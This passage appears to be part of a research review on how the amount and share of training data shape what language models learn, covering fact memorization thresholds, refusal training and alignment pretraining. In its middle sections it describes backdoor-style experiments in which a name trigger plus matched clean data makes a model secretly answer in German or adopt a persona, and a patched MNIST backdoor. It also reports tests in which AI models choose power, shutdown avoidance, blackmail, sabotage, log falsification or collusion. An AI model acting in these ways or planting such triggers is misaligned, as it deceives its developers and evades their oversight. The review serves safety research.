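The 70-million-parameter model had enough room for the biographies. The five facts in each biography contain about 46 bits, so 320,000 biographies contain about 15 million bits. Gu and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which models stored about 2 bits per parameter, which is about 140 million bits for a model of this size.

Their explanation is that the model had a better use for the space. Training lowers the total loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next token:

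total loss = r × (loss on biographies) + (1 − r) × (loss on web text)

The theory assumes that a fully trained model divides its limited capacity of M bits in whatever way minimizes this total.

Let q be the frequency of each fact within the biographies. Using one bit of capacity to store part of a fact lowers the loss on biographies by q and the total loss by rq. All the facts are equally common, so each bit used to store them lowers the loss by the same amount.

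Web text is different because the gains from learning more about it keep shrinking. The researchers assume that the loss on web text is C + A/M^α when the model uses all its capacity M on web text. C is the loss that no amount of capacity can remove, A sets the size of the removable part (this is not the A in the formula for training steps), and α controls how fast the gains shrink. One more bit of capacity then lowers the loss on web text by αA/M^(α+1), and the total loss by (1 − r) times that amount.

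If that bit is worth more than rq, the model does best to spend everything on web text and learn no facts. The two uses are equally valuable when

r/(1 − r) × q = αA / M^(α+1)

When r is small, 1 − r is close to 1, and the threshold ratio is approximately

r = αA / (q M^(α+1))

Just above this ratio, storing a fact becomes the better use of capacity. Every fact is worth the same, so the model should store them all, which is why the theory predicts a sudden jump. The formula does not include the length of training because it describes a model that has already learned as much as it usefully can.

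Other work supports the idea that models have a limited capacity and that different kinds of knowledge compete for it. *How much do language models memorize?* (2025) found that a model's total memorization of text levels off near its capacity, and *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (2026) argues that structured knowledge crowds out random facts. The figure of 2 bits per parameter is less certain. *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (2026) tuned the training of small models much more carefully and found that the number of facts they could memorize grew exponentially with the model's width. If models can hold more than the earlier experiments suggested, lack of space is even less likely to explain the missing biographies.

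### An example with two model sizes

To test how the threshold changes with model size, Gu and colleagues made some biographies more common than others and measured the frequency at which each model's accuracy dropped below 80 percent. This threshold frequency, rq in the formula, was inversely proportional to the number of parameters raised to the power 1.152. The theory had predicted an exponent of 1.283, based on how quickly the loss on web text fell as models got larger.

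A model with 410 million parameters is 5.86 times as large as one with 70 million. Since 5.86^1.152 is about 7.7, the larger model can learn facts that are about 7.7 times rarer. If the smaller model needs a fact to appear once per million tokens, the larger one needs it once per 7.7 million.

Under the Chinchilla rule, the smaller model trains on 1.4 billion tokens and the larger on 8.2 billion. A fact at the threshold appears 1,400 times in the first run and about 1,070 times in the second. A researcher who compared only these two runs would probably conclude that the model needs a roughly fixed number of exposures, even though the rule in this example is based entirely on share. If the larger model trained on 82 billion tokens instead, a fact at the same threshold would appear about 10,700 times. The backdoor runs that hold model size fixed avoid this problem.

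The relationship is less precise for real facts. Gu and colleagues tested 30 public models on questions drawn from Wikidata and used Wikipedia page views to estimate how common each fact was. Larger models generally knew rarer facts. But when the researchers used this trend to estimate GPT-4's size, the 95 percent confidence interval ran from 80 billion to 3.3 trillion parameters.

### Fewer facts or shorter ones

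According to the formula, a developer can make each fact more frequent within its dataset to get a model over the threshold without raising the mixing ratio. One way is to discard some of the facts. The table shows the results for the 410-million-parameter model at a mixing ratio of 20 percent, with 32 billion training tokens in every run.

| Biographies kept | Exposures to each | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
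| 1.28 million | About 50 | 0.4% |
| 800,000 | About 80 | 1.2% |
| 720,000 | About 89 | 39.8% |
| 640,000 | About 100 | 37.5% |
| 320,000 | About 200 | 23.5% |

The accuracy figures appear to cover all 1.28 million people, including those the researchers discarded, so a model trained on 320,000 biographies could score at most about 25 percent. That model learned nearly all the biographies it was shown. The model trained for longer on the full set also saw each biography about 200 times, yet it learned almost nothing. Biographies as a whole made up the same share of the data for both models, but each single biography made up a larger share for the model trained on fewer of them.

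In these results, the threshold share of a single biography was only three to four times lower in the larger model than in the smaller one, compared with 7.7 times in the worked example. The smaller model began to learn at a ratio between 25 and 30 percent with 320,000 biographies, and the larger one at 20 percent with between 720,000 and 800,000. The larger model had fewer exposures, which may explain part of the difference from the example.

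The second remedy is to restate the facts more briefly. Gu and colleagues took the opening paragraphs of 275,000 Wikipedia biographies, with ten paraphrases of each, and added short entries with only a name, birth date and occupation. They kept the mixing ratio at 10 percent, so the model made fewer passes through the enlarged dataset but encountered these facts more often. Adding entries equal to 10 percent of the original text roughly doubled the frequency of each fact, and the model learned about four times as many birth dates. With 30 percent, the frequency tripled and the model learned 20 times as many. The test covered only birth dates, so it doesn't show what happened to the details that the short entries left out.

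*Cram Less to Fit More* (Ye, Feldman and Talwar, 2026) found a similar benefit from removing facts. The researchers pruned Wikipedia text so that it contained fewer facts and the remaining ones appeared at more even frequencies. A model with 110 million parameters trained on the pruned text memorized 1.3 times as many facts as it did with standard training, matching a model with 1.3 billion parameters trained on the full text.

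### Whether a behavior has a threshold too

A general rule such as "refuse dangerous requests" may need much less capacity than a large collection of facts. Picking one rule out of a million equally likely ones takes 20 bits, less than half of what one biography takes. In *Learning Rules, Memorizing Facts*, Xu, Guo and colleagues (2026) analyzed models that have to fit both rules and facts into the same limited capacity. In their experiments on small models, raising the number of rules from 16 to 6,400 while keeping the number of training examples the same made models of a given size accept more false facts, because thousands of rules compete with facts for capacity.

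No one has measured how many bits a refusal rule takes, and estimates for other abilities vary widely. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* looked for the shortest program that could adapt a pretrained model to a task. A 4,358-bit program, which holds about as much information as 96 of the biographies, raised Olmo 3 32B's accuracy on grade-school math problems to 72 percent. The best results on following instructions required a program of about 10 million bits, equivalent to about 220,000 biographies. Both program lengths are upper limits, since shorter programs may exist.

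The capacity theory shows why the difference matters. Suppose a rule takes K bits to store and saves L bits of loss every time it applies. Each bit used to store the rule then reduces the average loss by the rule's frequency times L/K. For a biography, L and K are equal, because storing 46 bits saves 46 bits of loss. If refusing takes 4,358 bits to store and saves 20 bits per refusal, refusals have to appear about 220 times as often as a single biography to save as much per bit. In the 70-million-parameter model, the threshold would be about 0.02 percent of the data for refusals the length of a biography, compared with nearly 30 percent for all the biographies together. If refusing takes 10 million bits, the threshold would be nearly half the data. The saving of 20 bits is only a guess, but the number of bits needed to store the rule clearly matters far more than the number of examples that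 express it.

Gu and colleagues tested one general rule, finding the largest number in a list of 30. A 70-million-parameter model reached 60 percent accuracy after fewer than 3,500 different examples, which made up less than 0.01 percent of its training data. Always answering 99 would have been right 26 percent of the time, so the model had partly learned the rule. Models still learned the skill only above a threshold in both model size and mixing ratio. The researchers did not repeat the test with equal numbers of examples at different ratios, so it is unclear whether the mixing-ratio threshold depends on the number of examples or their share of the data.

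Capacity may not be the only cause of a threshold. Dong (2026), in *The Kinetics of Training*, mixed passages of repeated tokens into ordinary text to teach models to recognize and continue a repeated sequence. A 70-million-parameter model did not learn this in any of 12 runs where these passages made up 26 percent or less of the data, but learned it in four of five runs at 28 percent. The threshold fell to about 17 percent at 410 million parameters, a much slower decline than for the biographies. Dong attributes the threshold to the learning process, in which several parts of the skill have to form at the same time and training on other data keeps undoing partial progress. If so, a rule that takes little capacity could still have a high threshold.

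In Dong's experiments with even smaller models, whether a threshold appeared depended on the rest of the data. There was no threshold when the rest was random tokens, which contain nothing to learn, or a single skill that the model mastered quickly. There was one when the rest consisted of 24 skills, so that the model always had more to learn. Ordinary web text is closer to the 24-skill case. But a pretrained model may already have most of what it needs to refuse a harmful request, which would make this kind of threshold less of an obstacle in fine-tuning than in training from scratch.

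A model also needed continued examples to keep a skill it had learned. Dong taught the small models a skill with examples that made up 25 percent of the data, then lowered the share. All eight kept the skill at 2 percent, five at 0.5 percent, two at 0.1 percent and none at zero. That puts the threshold for keeping the skill between about 0.1 and 0.5 percent, roughly the range in which learning it became unreliable. If behaviors work the same way, a model could lose one it had learned if that behavior's share of the later data fell below the threshold.

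## Training examples whose effect grows as other data is added

Adding other data to a training set usually weakens a behavior or leaves it unchanged. In experiments by Clarke and colleagues, some behaviors appeared only after the researchers added data that did not demonstrate those behaviors. The same examples could produce a behavior when they made up 5 percent of the data but not when they made up all of it.

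### Number lists, bird names and digits

The first experiment used subliminal learning, in which a model picks up another model's trait through training data that seems unrelated to that trait. The researchers told Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, to respond only in German, and had it continue lists of numbers for a user named Michael. They kept only responses made up entirely of numbers, so the data contained no German. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of Qwen on these lists and asked it everyday questions.

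After training on 5,000 of the lists, the copy never answered in German. The researchers then added 100,000 clean lists, which the original Qwen had written for users with other names or no name, without the German instruction. A copy trained on both sets answered in German for 72 percent of the prompts that mentioned Michael and for none of the others.

The extra training that comes with a larger dataset doesn't explain the result. When the researchers trained on the 5,000 lists alone for as many updates as the full mixture, the model still never used German. A model trained on 100,000 lists from the German-speaking teacher and no clean ones used German at most 4 percent of the time. The researchers did not repeat these checks for the smaller mixtures.

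The second experiment had no teacher model. The researchers took 208 outdated bird names from an 1838 book by John James Audubon and wrote 600 examples in which Michael asks for a bird and gets one of these names. After training on them, Qwen answered about 8 percent of general questions from Michael like someone from the 19th century. The researchers then added 20,000 examples in which James or Alice asks the same thing and gets a name from the book that is still in use. The rate rose to 71.9 percent for Michael and stayed low for people with other names.

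That figure is probably too high, because the language model that did the scoring was lenient. A person checked 220 responses from a different model, all of which the scorer had counted as 19th-century, and found a coherent persona in only 55 percent. But the increase is too large for lenient scoring to explain.

The third experiment used a small network that classifies handwritten digits from the standard MNIST image set. The researchers put a white patch in the corner of 500 images of the digits 0 to 4 and labeled them all as 7. They also included correctly labeled images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 without the patch. When they tested the network on new images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 with the patch, it classified 9.8 percent of them as 7. When the training data also included 9,000 ordinary images of 0 to 4, the figure was 60.5 percent. Every run had the same number of updates, so the network trained on each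 mislabeled image about 38 times without the added images and only about 8 times with them.

### Why contrast helps

In the 5,000 lists, the name Michael always appears with the task of continuing a list. The model can fit these lists by changing how it continues lists in general, without learning anything about the name. That change isn't visible when someone asks for a story. The clean lists have the same task without the name or the trait, so they show that the name, not the task, predicts the trait.

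Two other results support this explanation. When the researchers removed the names from all the examples, the rate of German responses fell to zero in all nine settings, including some where it had been above 90 percent. They also measured how far training had moved the model's internal activations in the direction associated with answering in German. For prompts that mentioned Michael, the shift was about six times as large after training on 5,000 German-teacher lists and 100,000 clean ones as after training on 100,000 German-teacher lists alone.

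The clean data has to resemble the other examples. When the researchers replaced all the clean lists with general instructions from Alpaca, the model never answered in German. When they replaced half of them, the rate fell from 34 percent to 28 or 10 percent, depending on the source of the answers to the instructions. Unrelated data may therefore weaken the effect, though these models also had fewer clean lists to learn from. In the bird experiment, the rate in Qwen was highest, at 60 percent, when the clean data gave the modern names of the same birds that Michael's examples named in the old style. The rate was about 40 percent when the clean data named other birds and almost zero when it consisted of general instructions.

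Researchers used contrast in a similar way before large language models were common. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, asked people to edit documents just enough to change the correct label, for example from positive to negative. Classifiers trained on only the originals or only the edited versions relied on irrelevant details, such as mentions of a genre, but classifiers trained on both relied on them less. Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining The Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, then used a simple linear model, as Clarke and colleagues do, to study why this works.

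### The regression model

Ridge regression chooses weights that minimize the squared prediction errors plus a penalty for large weights. The penalty represents the tendency of a fine-tuned model to stay close to the original. Clarke and colleagues use two weights, one for the task and one for the trigger, which is a name. They assume that the model represents the task much more strongly than the name, so a small weight on the task can produce the trait with a lower penalty than a large weight on the name.

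Let n_p be the number of examples associated with the trait and n_c the number of clean ones. The response to the trigger alone, as a fraction of the full trait, is

L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c))

Here a and c are the penalties on the task and the trigger, measured in numbers of examples, and a is much smaller than c. The value of q ranges from 0 for unrelated clean data to 1 for clean data with exactly the same task.

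With the paper's illustrative values of a = 50 and c = 1,500, L is 0.03 for 5,000 trait examples alone. Adding 5,000 closely matched clean examples raises it to 0.63, and adding 100,000 instead raises it to 0.76. It can't go above 0.77 because the limit is 1/(1 + c/n_p), which depends only on the number of trait examples. With 500 trait examples, the limit is 0.25.

The experiments also showed that the effect required a minimum number of German-teacher lists. With 100,000 clean lists, the model answered Michael in German 0 percent of the time after training on 400 German-teacher lists, 18 percent after 500, 33 percent after 650 and 70 percent after 1,500. A minimum share doesn't explain the results nearly as well. The rate peaked at 16 percent when 500 German-teacher lists made up 1 percent of the data, but at 42 percent or more when 1,500 made up only 0.4 percent.

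But when there were barely enough examples, dilution eventually lowered the rate. With 500 German-teacher lists, it peaked at 10 to 24 percent among 25,000 clean lists, but at no more than 2 percent among 200,000. With 500 German-teacher lists among 100,000 clean ones, the model never used German when trained in batches of 16, 32 or 64, but sometimes did with batches of 128 or 256. The researchers suggest that the model needs about one German-teacher list per batch, which would amount to a minimum share for any given batch size. This can't be a strict rule, because 1,500 lists still worked when there was only one for every two batches.

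The regression model has no batches, so it can't reproduce these results. It also wrongly implies that trait examples alone never work, however many there are. Gemma 3 4B, a small model from Google, learned to answer Michael in German from 50,000 or more German-teacher lists without any clean ones. Clean data was therefore necessary only when the number of trait examples was intermediate.

*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* raises another problem for the ridge formula. In it, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a student, a Qwen model, on number lists from a teacher that had been told to love cats. Penalties that kept the student's weights small strengthened the preference it acquired, whereas a larger penalty in the ridge formula always lowers L. The experiment had no trigger or clean data, so it does not test the formula directly, but it suggests that a ridge penalty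 poorly describes what constrains fine-tuning.

The two studies also differ on whether repetition can replace new examples. In most of the students that Feng and colleagues trained, 40 passes over 10,000 lists had less effect than two passes over 25,800. Clarke and colleagues found that ten passes over 5,000 German-teacher lists and 100,000 clean ones (72 to 77 percent) worked nearly as well as a single pass over ten times as many of each (84 percent). Repetition may work better once there are enough different examples.

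### How one model can produce a count or a share

The same kind of regression can lead to either hypothesis, depending on how the penalty changes with the size of the dataset. The calculation below is an illustration and is not a result from the paper. Suppose there are N trait examples with the trigger and M clean examples of the same task without it. The weights w1 for the task and w2 for the trigger minimize

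N(w1 + s·w2 − 1)² + M·w1² + λ(w1² + w2²)

where s is the strength of the trigger and λ sets the size of the penalty. The first term is small when trait examples produce a response of 1, and the second when clean examples produce a response of 0. Setting both derivatives to zero gives the response to the trigger alone:

s·w2 = 1 / (1 + λ/(N·s²) + λ/(s²(M + λ)))

This is the paper's formula with q = 1, a = λ and c = λ/s². As M grows, the last term in the denominator goes to zero and the response approaches Ns²/(Ns² + λ). It reaches one half at a fixed count, N = λ/s², no matter how much more clean data there is.

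If the squared errors are averaged over all the examples instead of summed, and the penalty stays the same, multiplying through by N + M gives the original expression with λ multiplied by N + M. The response then depends only on the trait examples' share of the data. The table compares the two cases for s = 0.1, with penalties chosen to give nearly the same answer at 100,000 clean examples.

| Clean examples | Trait examples needed for a response of one half, errors added up (λ = 10) | Trait examples needed for a response of one half, errors averaged (λ = 0.0001) |
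|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1,110 | 100 |
| 100,000 | 1,010 | 1,020 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 10,200 |

Language models are usually trained on an averaged loss, but this does not necessarily make the requirement a fixed share of the data. In linear models, stopping training early acts much like a ridge penalty that weakens as the number of updates grows. In a single pass, ten times as much data means ten times as many updates, which would roughly cancel the effect of averaging and make the requirement a fixed count again. If the number of updates stayed the same, the requirement would be closer to a fixed share. Either rule could therefore arise, but a model with two weights is no evidence about which one holds for large language models.

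### Contrary examples with the same trigger

Clean examples that contain the trigger have the opposite effect, because they teach the model not to show the trait when the trigger is present. Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues studied this in six combinations of models and traits in *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026). In one, a model learned to answer in French, the wanted trait, and in capital letters, the unwanted one. Most of the training examples had a prompt that asked for the unwanted trait. The researchers replaced up to half of the responses to that prompt with ones that showed only the wanted trait. On average, the unwanted trait weakened under the prompt, roughly in line with the share of responses that still showed it.

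The researchers kept the total amount of training constant, so the number of responses with the unwanted trait fell along with their share. The regression illustration suggests why share could matter in this case. If K examples contain the trigger but not the trait, and there is plenty of other clean data, the response to the trigger approaches Ns²/((N + K)s² + λ). It reaches one half when

N = K + λ/s²

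The number of trait examples required is a fixed count, λ/s², plus one for every contrary example. If λ/s² is 1,000, raising the number of contrary examples from 100 to 100,000 raises the requirement from 1,100 to 101,000. If contrary examples make up a constant fraction of a growing dataset, the requirement eventually grows in proportion to the dataset, even though the rest of the data doesn't raise it.

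### What contrast might do for refusal

Refusal is conditional too, since a model should refuse harmful requests and answer the rest. Here the trigger is the harm in a request, and the task is responding to the user. A model could fit a dataset containing only refusals by refusing everything. Adding harmless requests with helpful answers may teach it to refuse only harmful requests. Clarke and colleagues did not test refusal, so this is an inference from the experiments with names and digits. Two other studies test part of it.

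Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, rewrote harmful training requests to remove the harm and keep everything else. For example, a request for help with stealing documents from a filing cabinet became one about retrieving them legally. They then fine-tuned a version of Llama 3 8B that had no safety training. The fine-tuning data combined refusals of the harmful requests with either 248 rewritten requests with answers or about 22,000 general examples from Alpaca. The model trained with the Alpaca examples refused 57 percent of ordinary requests on one test and 99 percent of database questions on another, compared with 21 percent and 5 percent for the model trained with the rewritten requests.

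As in the bird experiment, closely matched examples worked best. When Xue and colleagues used looser rewrites that left out some of the original details, the model refused 55 to 60 percent of the ordinary requests, about as many as with Alpaca. But the closely matched requests also made the model slightly less likely to refuse harmful requests. On one set of these, it failed to refuse 8 percent, compared with 1.4 percent with Alpaca.

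The second study, *Safety for Whom?* (López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues, 2026), found a similar trade-off. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B to refuse requests for political manipulation while still answering other questions about politics. They then added about 5,000 harmless counterparts of the harmful requests to the training data. On new pairs of requests, wrongful refusals fell from 33 to 4 percent, but correct refusals also fell, from 92 to 88 percent.

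In both studies, the harmless requests taught the model when to refuse, but they did not make it refuse more of the harmful ones. The digit experiment had a similar result when the researchers tested the network on 0 to 4, the digits they had mislabeled in training. The network almost always classified patched images of these digits as 7, whether or not its training included clean data. Without clean data, it also classified 83.5 percent of the unpatched images as 7, and adding clean images corrected this. Refusal may likewise be easy enough to learn that the harmless requests mainly limit when the model refuses.

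A developer may not need many different contrast examples. Dymkiewicz and colleagues took clean examples that made up 5 percent of their data, paired them with varied prompts that did not ask for the unwanted trait, and repeated them until they filled 25 percent of the training data. This kept the trait from appearing under other prompts about as well as filling 25 or 50 percent of the data with distinct clean examples. They did not study refusal, so the proportions may not carry over to it.

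No one has tested whether adding harmless requests can make a small number of refusal examples more effective. Researchers would have to keep the number of refusal examples fixed, at too few to work reliably, and add increasing numbers of answered harmless requests that closely resemble harmful ones. If the model then refused harmful requests more often, fewer refusal examples would be needed as this part of the dataset grew, which corresponds to a negative γ.

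## Pretraining documents that depict well-behaved AI

Besides training a model on examples of refusals and helpful answers, developers can add documents about well-behaved AI to its pretraining data. Ordinary web text already contains many documents about AI, including science fiction about murderous computers and research papers on models that deceive their developers. A model trained on this text may come to expect AI assistants to misbehave, and then do so itself when a developer tells it that it is an AI assistant. Researchers call this self-fulfilling misalignment. The opposite effect, self-fulfilling alignment, would occur if documents about well-behaved AI led a model to behave well.

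In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested both ideas by training models from scratch. When documents about well-behaved AI made up about 1 percent of the data, the rate of misaligned choices on a multiple-choice test fell from 45 to 9 percent. OpenAI then tried some of the same documents on a more capable model and found little benefit outside similar tests. OpenAI used far fewer documents, so dilution is an obvious possible explanation, but the two experiments also differed in almost every other way.

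### The documents and the test

Tice and colleagues wanted a test that small models could take. They had Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, write 4,174 questions that put an AI in a difficult situation and offer it two choices. In one question, the AI is designing its successor and can align it with either the developer's specification or the AI's own values. The misaligned choice usually gives the AI an advantage, such as more power or a way to avoid shutdown. Claude based 2,671 questions on articles, essays and podcasts about AI safety, and the other 1,503 on a textbook.

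For each article question, language models wrote thousands of documents about an AI in a similar situation. On average, 2,815 of these showed the AI choosing the aligned action and explained why it rejected the alternative, and 2,780 showed it choosing the misaligned one. The documents were news stories, research papers, lecture transcripts, textbook chapters, science fiction and plot summaries. The full set contains about 7.5 million aligned documents of roughly 730 tokens each. The researchers made no documents for the textbook questions, to check whether the effect extended to situations the documents did not cover.

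They then trained models of 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of web text, followed by 50 billion tokens of midtraining. One model had only this data. Another also had 5 billion tokens of aligned documents in pretraining and 500 million in midtraining, about 1 percent of each stage. A third had the same amount of misaligned documents. For a fourth, the researchers used a keyword list to remove nearly all text about AI and replaced it with other web text. The table gives the percentage of misaligned choices before post-training.

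| Training data | Article questions | Textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary data | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Misaligned documents added | 51% | 40% |
| Aligned documents added | 9% | 6% |

These figures are averages over eight versions of each prompt, but the researchers trained each model only once. The effect of the aligned documents is too large for that to matter much. The six-point increase from the misaligned documents is less certain, especially because it did not appear on the textbook questions.

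Removing text about AI helped, which suggests that ordinary writing about AI encourages misaligned answers, but adding aligned documents helped much more. Tice and colleagues also did both at once, which gives some evidence on whether the aligned documents' share of the text about AI matters. The keyword list had flagged 9.3 percent of the pretraining data, or about 46 billion tokens. The 5 billion tokens of aligned documents therefore made up about a tenth of the text about AI in the unfiltered data, but nearly all of it in the filtered data.

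This roughly tenfold increase in the share of aligned documents, with their number unchanged, lowered misaligned choices on the article questions from 9 to 4 percent. After post-training, the difference largely disappeared. The share of related text evidently mattered little here, although the rate was already too low to fall much further. The keyword list also caught much harmless text, so it is unknown how much the balance between aligned and truly contrary documents changed.

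### What survived further training

All the models went through the same post-training, with fine-tuning on 2.15 million conversations and preference tuning on about 270,000 pairs of responses, both of which included safety examples. When the prompt described the models as helpful, honest and harmless assistants, the model trained on ordinary data made misaligned choices 34 percent of the time, compared with 9 percent for the model trained on aligned documents. Without that prompt, the rates were 35 and 13 percent.

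The effect also persisted when the researchers fine-tuned the models on another 728 million tokens of multiple-choice questions and Python code. But fine-tuning on harmful medical, financial or sports advice made every model broadly misaligned, and the aligned documents did not consistently protect against this. As with backdoors, contrary examples did more damage than a large amount of unrelated data.

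Surprisingly, after post-training, the model that had trained on misaligned documents throughout made misaligned choices only 21 percent of the time with the helpful-assistant prompt, compared with 34 percent for the model trained on ordinary data. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behavior may make that behavior easier for post-training to target. When the misaligned documents appeared only near the end of training, the final model's rate rose to 42 or 43 percent.

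### A tenth of the documents, added late

The researchers also tried adding the aligned documents only in midtraining, or only in a short extra stage after it. The extra stage contained 500 million tokens of aligned documents and 500 million tokens repeated from midtraining. The table gives results for the article questions.

| When the aligned documents appeared | Tokens of aligned documents | Their share of all training tokens | Misaligned choices before post-training | After post-training, no system prompt | After post-training, helpful-assistant prompt |
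|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | 0% | 45% | 35% | 34% |
| Throughout | 5.5 billion | 1% | 9% | 13% | 9% |
| Midtraining only | 500 million | 0.09% | 6% | 24% | 14% |
| Extra final stage only | 500 million | 0.09% | 1% | 15% | 9% |

Before post-training, the models that trained on the documents late did better than the model that saw eleven times as many, spread throughout training. After post-training, the model that saw them throughout was best or tied for best, but the model that saw 500 million tokens of them in the final stage came close. So in this test, the documents didn't need to make up 1 percent of the whole corpus to be effective.

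The last two rows have the same number of aligned tokens and almost the same total amount of data, but the documents made up 1 percent of midtraining in one and 50 percent of the extra stage in the other. The more concentrated version did better after post-training, but the experiment can't show whether this was because the documents were more concentrated or because they came last.

None of these comparisons shows how little aligned text would have been enough. The researchers tested the models every 8.4 billion tokens during midtraining and found that the rates usually settled fairly early. At 1 percent, 8.4 billion tokens include about 84 million tokens of aligned documents, so the amount needed may be much lower than 500 million. However, midtraining also taught the models to answer multiple-choice questions, and some of the early change may have come from that. Tice and colleagues did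 not compare different amounts of aligned text within one stage, but *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (O'Brien, Young and colleagues, 2026) later did so with a related kind of document.

### OpenAI's test on a more capable model

In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* described an experiment with part of the same dataset. The researchers started with a pretrained model about the size of o4-mini, a small reasoning model that OpenAI had released the year before. They trained one copy on 230,000 aligned documents (about 340 million tokens) and another on 230,000 misaligned documents, with no other data mixed in. A third copy skipped this stage.

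All three copies then went through fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on math, coding and other reasoning problems. The researchers left out safety training because it might have strengthened or hidden the effect of the documents. They then gave the models three kinds of test and had them reason before each answer.

On the multiple-choice questions from Tice and colleagues, the copy trained on aligned documents did best and the one trained on misaligned documents did worst, as expected. The gaps between copies were smaller than in the original study, partly because all three scored much higher. On the textbook questions, the gaps were smaller still.

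The seven chat tests covered behaviors such as deception, willingness to blackmail, and compliance with OpenAI's published rules for its models. The copy trained on aligned documents and the copy trained on misaligned ones scored similarly on five of them. The aligned-document copy did better on the blackmail test, while the misaligned-document copy did better on a benchmark of concern for human well-being. Both did at least as well as the third copy on all seven tests.

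In the agent tests, the models could secretly break rules during a task or cheat on coding problems that had no honest solution. The three copies' average scores did not differ significantly. The copy trained on aligned documents behaved best on tests of falsifying logs and colluding with other agents, but worst on a test that involved checking long documents.

### Why dilution is not enough to explain the difference

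The two experiments differed in at least seven ways.

| | Tice and colleagues | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 6.9 billion parameters | Similar in size to o4-mini |
| Aligned documents | 5.5 billion tokens, or 500 million in the late versions | 340 million tokens |
| Documents per scenario | About 2,800 in the full set | About 86, if spread evenly |
| Share of the stage | 1%, or 50% in the extra final stage | 100% |
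| Insertion point | Throughout, in midtraining or just after it | Between pretraining and post-training |
| Later training | Fine-tuning and preference tuning, with safety examples | Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on reasoning, without safety examples |
| Main tests | Multiple-choice questions | Multiple-choice questions, chat and agent tasks |

OpenAI did not publish the amount of pretraining data. If it was 10 trillion tokens, the aligned documents would equal about 0.003 percent of it, roughly a three-hundredth of the share that Tice and colleagues used. But all of that pretraining came before the documents, so it could not weaken what the model learned from them. A longer pretraining run might make a model harder to change, though the backdoor experiments on copies of Pythia showed no sign of this. Tice and colleagues also got a large effect from 500 million tokens added after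 everything else, only about 1.5 times as many as OpenAI used.

The multiple-choice results are also hard to explain by dilution alone, because the model had learned something from the documents and still showed it after reinforcement learning. A model may learn a narrow lesson from a few documents and a broader one from many, in which case more documents would have helped on the other tests. But that explanation is about how many documents a model needs to generalize, and it could be true whatever the size of the corpus.

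On the chat tests, both aligned and misaligned documents tended to move the model toward better behavior, whereas dilution should also have pulled the scores of both trained copies back toward those of the third. OpenAI's researchers suggest that training on documents about alignment may have made the subject more prominent to the model, whichever choice the AI in the document made. The low rate for Tice and colleagues' model trained with misaligned documents throughout is consistent with this.

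Most importantly, Tice and colleagues did not run chat or agent tests like OpenAI's. They explain that their models were too weak for realistic agent tasks. No one knows how a model trained with 1 percent aligned documents would have done on OpenAI's tests, so the two studies might have agreed if they had used the same ones.

OpenAI's researchers say that 340 million tokens might not be enough to produce the behavior they wanted, but they did not try a larger amount. They also raise other possibilities, including using other kinds of documents and adding them earlier.

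### Evidence from other documents

Results from Anthropic make it less likely that OpenAI simply used too few tokens. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trained a base model on 14 million tokens of stories about an AI that follows Anthropic's constitution, which describes the character and values the company wants its Claude models to have. This was about 1/24 as much text as OpenAI used, and the stories did not target the situations in the tests. After fine-tuning on ordinary conversations, the model still misbehaved significantly less often in agent scenarios that tempted it to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime.

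A much larger set, which combined stories with documents about the constitution, lowered the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent. Larger sets generally did better, but the smaller sets were not random samples of the larger ones, so the trend partly reflects differences in content. The researchers also did not vary the amount of other data, so it remains unclear whether the effect depends on the number of these documents or their share of the data.

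The gains in Anthropic's experiment persisted through reinforcement learning, unlike most of the gains in OpenAI's. But Anthropic's training environments rewarded harmless behavior, while OpenAI's rewarded only correct solutions to reasoning problems. The documents may need later training that builds on them. In *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026), models were first trained on documents about different sets of rules and then given identical alignment fine-tuning. The models could end up with different values depending on the documents, so the documents affected what the models learned from the fine-tuning examples.

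The timing of such text within pretraining may also matter. Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, added first-person reflections on a text's moral content to about a tenth of their pretraining documents. The reflections averaged 53 tokens and made up about 0.55 percent of the training data. The researchers compared models trained on the reflections from the start with models trained on them only in the last stage of pretraining.

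In a 3-billion-parameter model trained on 500 billion tokens, early insertion reduced risky choices by 19 percentage points more than late insertion on moral dilemmas unlike anything in the reflections. The advantage was only about 4 points in a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens. Late insertion made models at least as resistant to jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around safety training. If the same holds for documents about AI, adding them late could be enough for familiar tests but not for unfamiliar ones, which is roughly the pattern OpenAI found.

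The number of reflections and their share of the data were the same for early and late insertion, so neither can explain the gap. Minder and colleagues also found that the benefit on the dilemmas depended on post-training with responses that expressed the same values in a similar way. Most of the benefit was absent after post-training with ordinary responses to the same prompts. OpenAI's post-training contained no responses that expressed the values in this way, which could also explain part of its result.

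*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) notes that other evidence on how long the effects last is mixed. A study summarized by the University of Oxford found that midtraining on a constitution made models less willing to blackmail and improved their answers to unfamiliar safety questions. Some other benefits faded, particularly when models faced pressure or conflicting values.

### Whether the test is too close to the documents

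One objection to the original result is that the researchers generated the documents from the test questions. A model could learn that the AI in these documents always picks the cooperative option, and then pick it on the test, without becoming more trustworthy in other settings.

The textbook questions are the main evidence that the model learned something more general than the answers to particular scenarios. No training documents matched these questions, yet the rate of misaligned choices on them still fell from 40 to 6 percent. But the same model wrote these questions and the others, in the same two-choice format and about many of the same dangers, so they only test generalization fairly close to the training documents.

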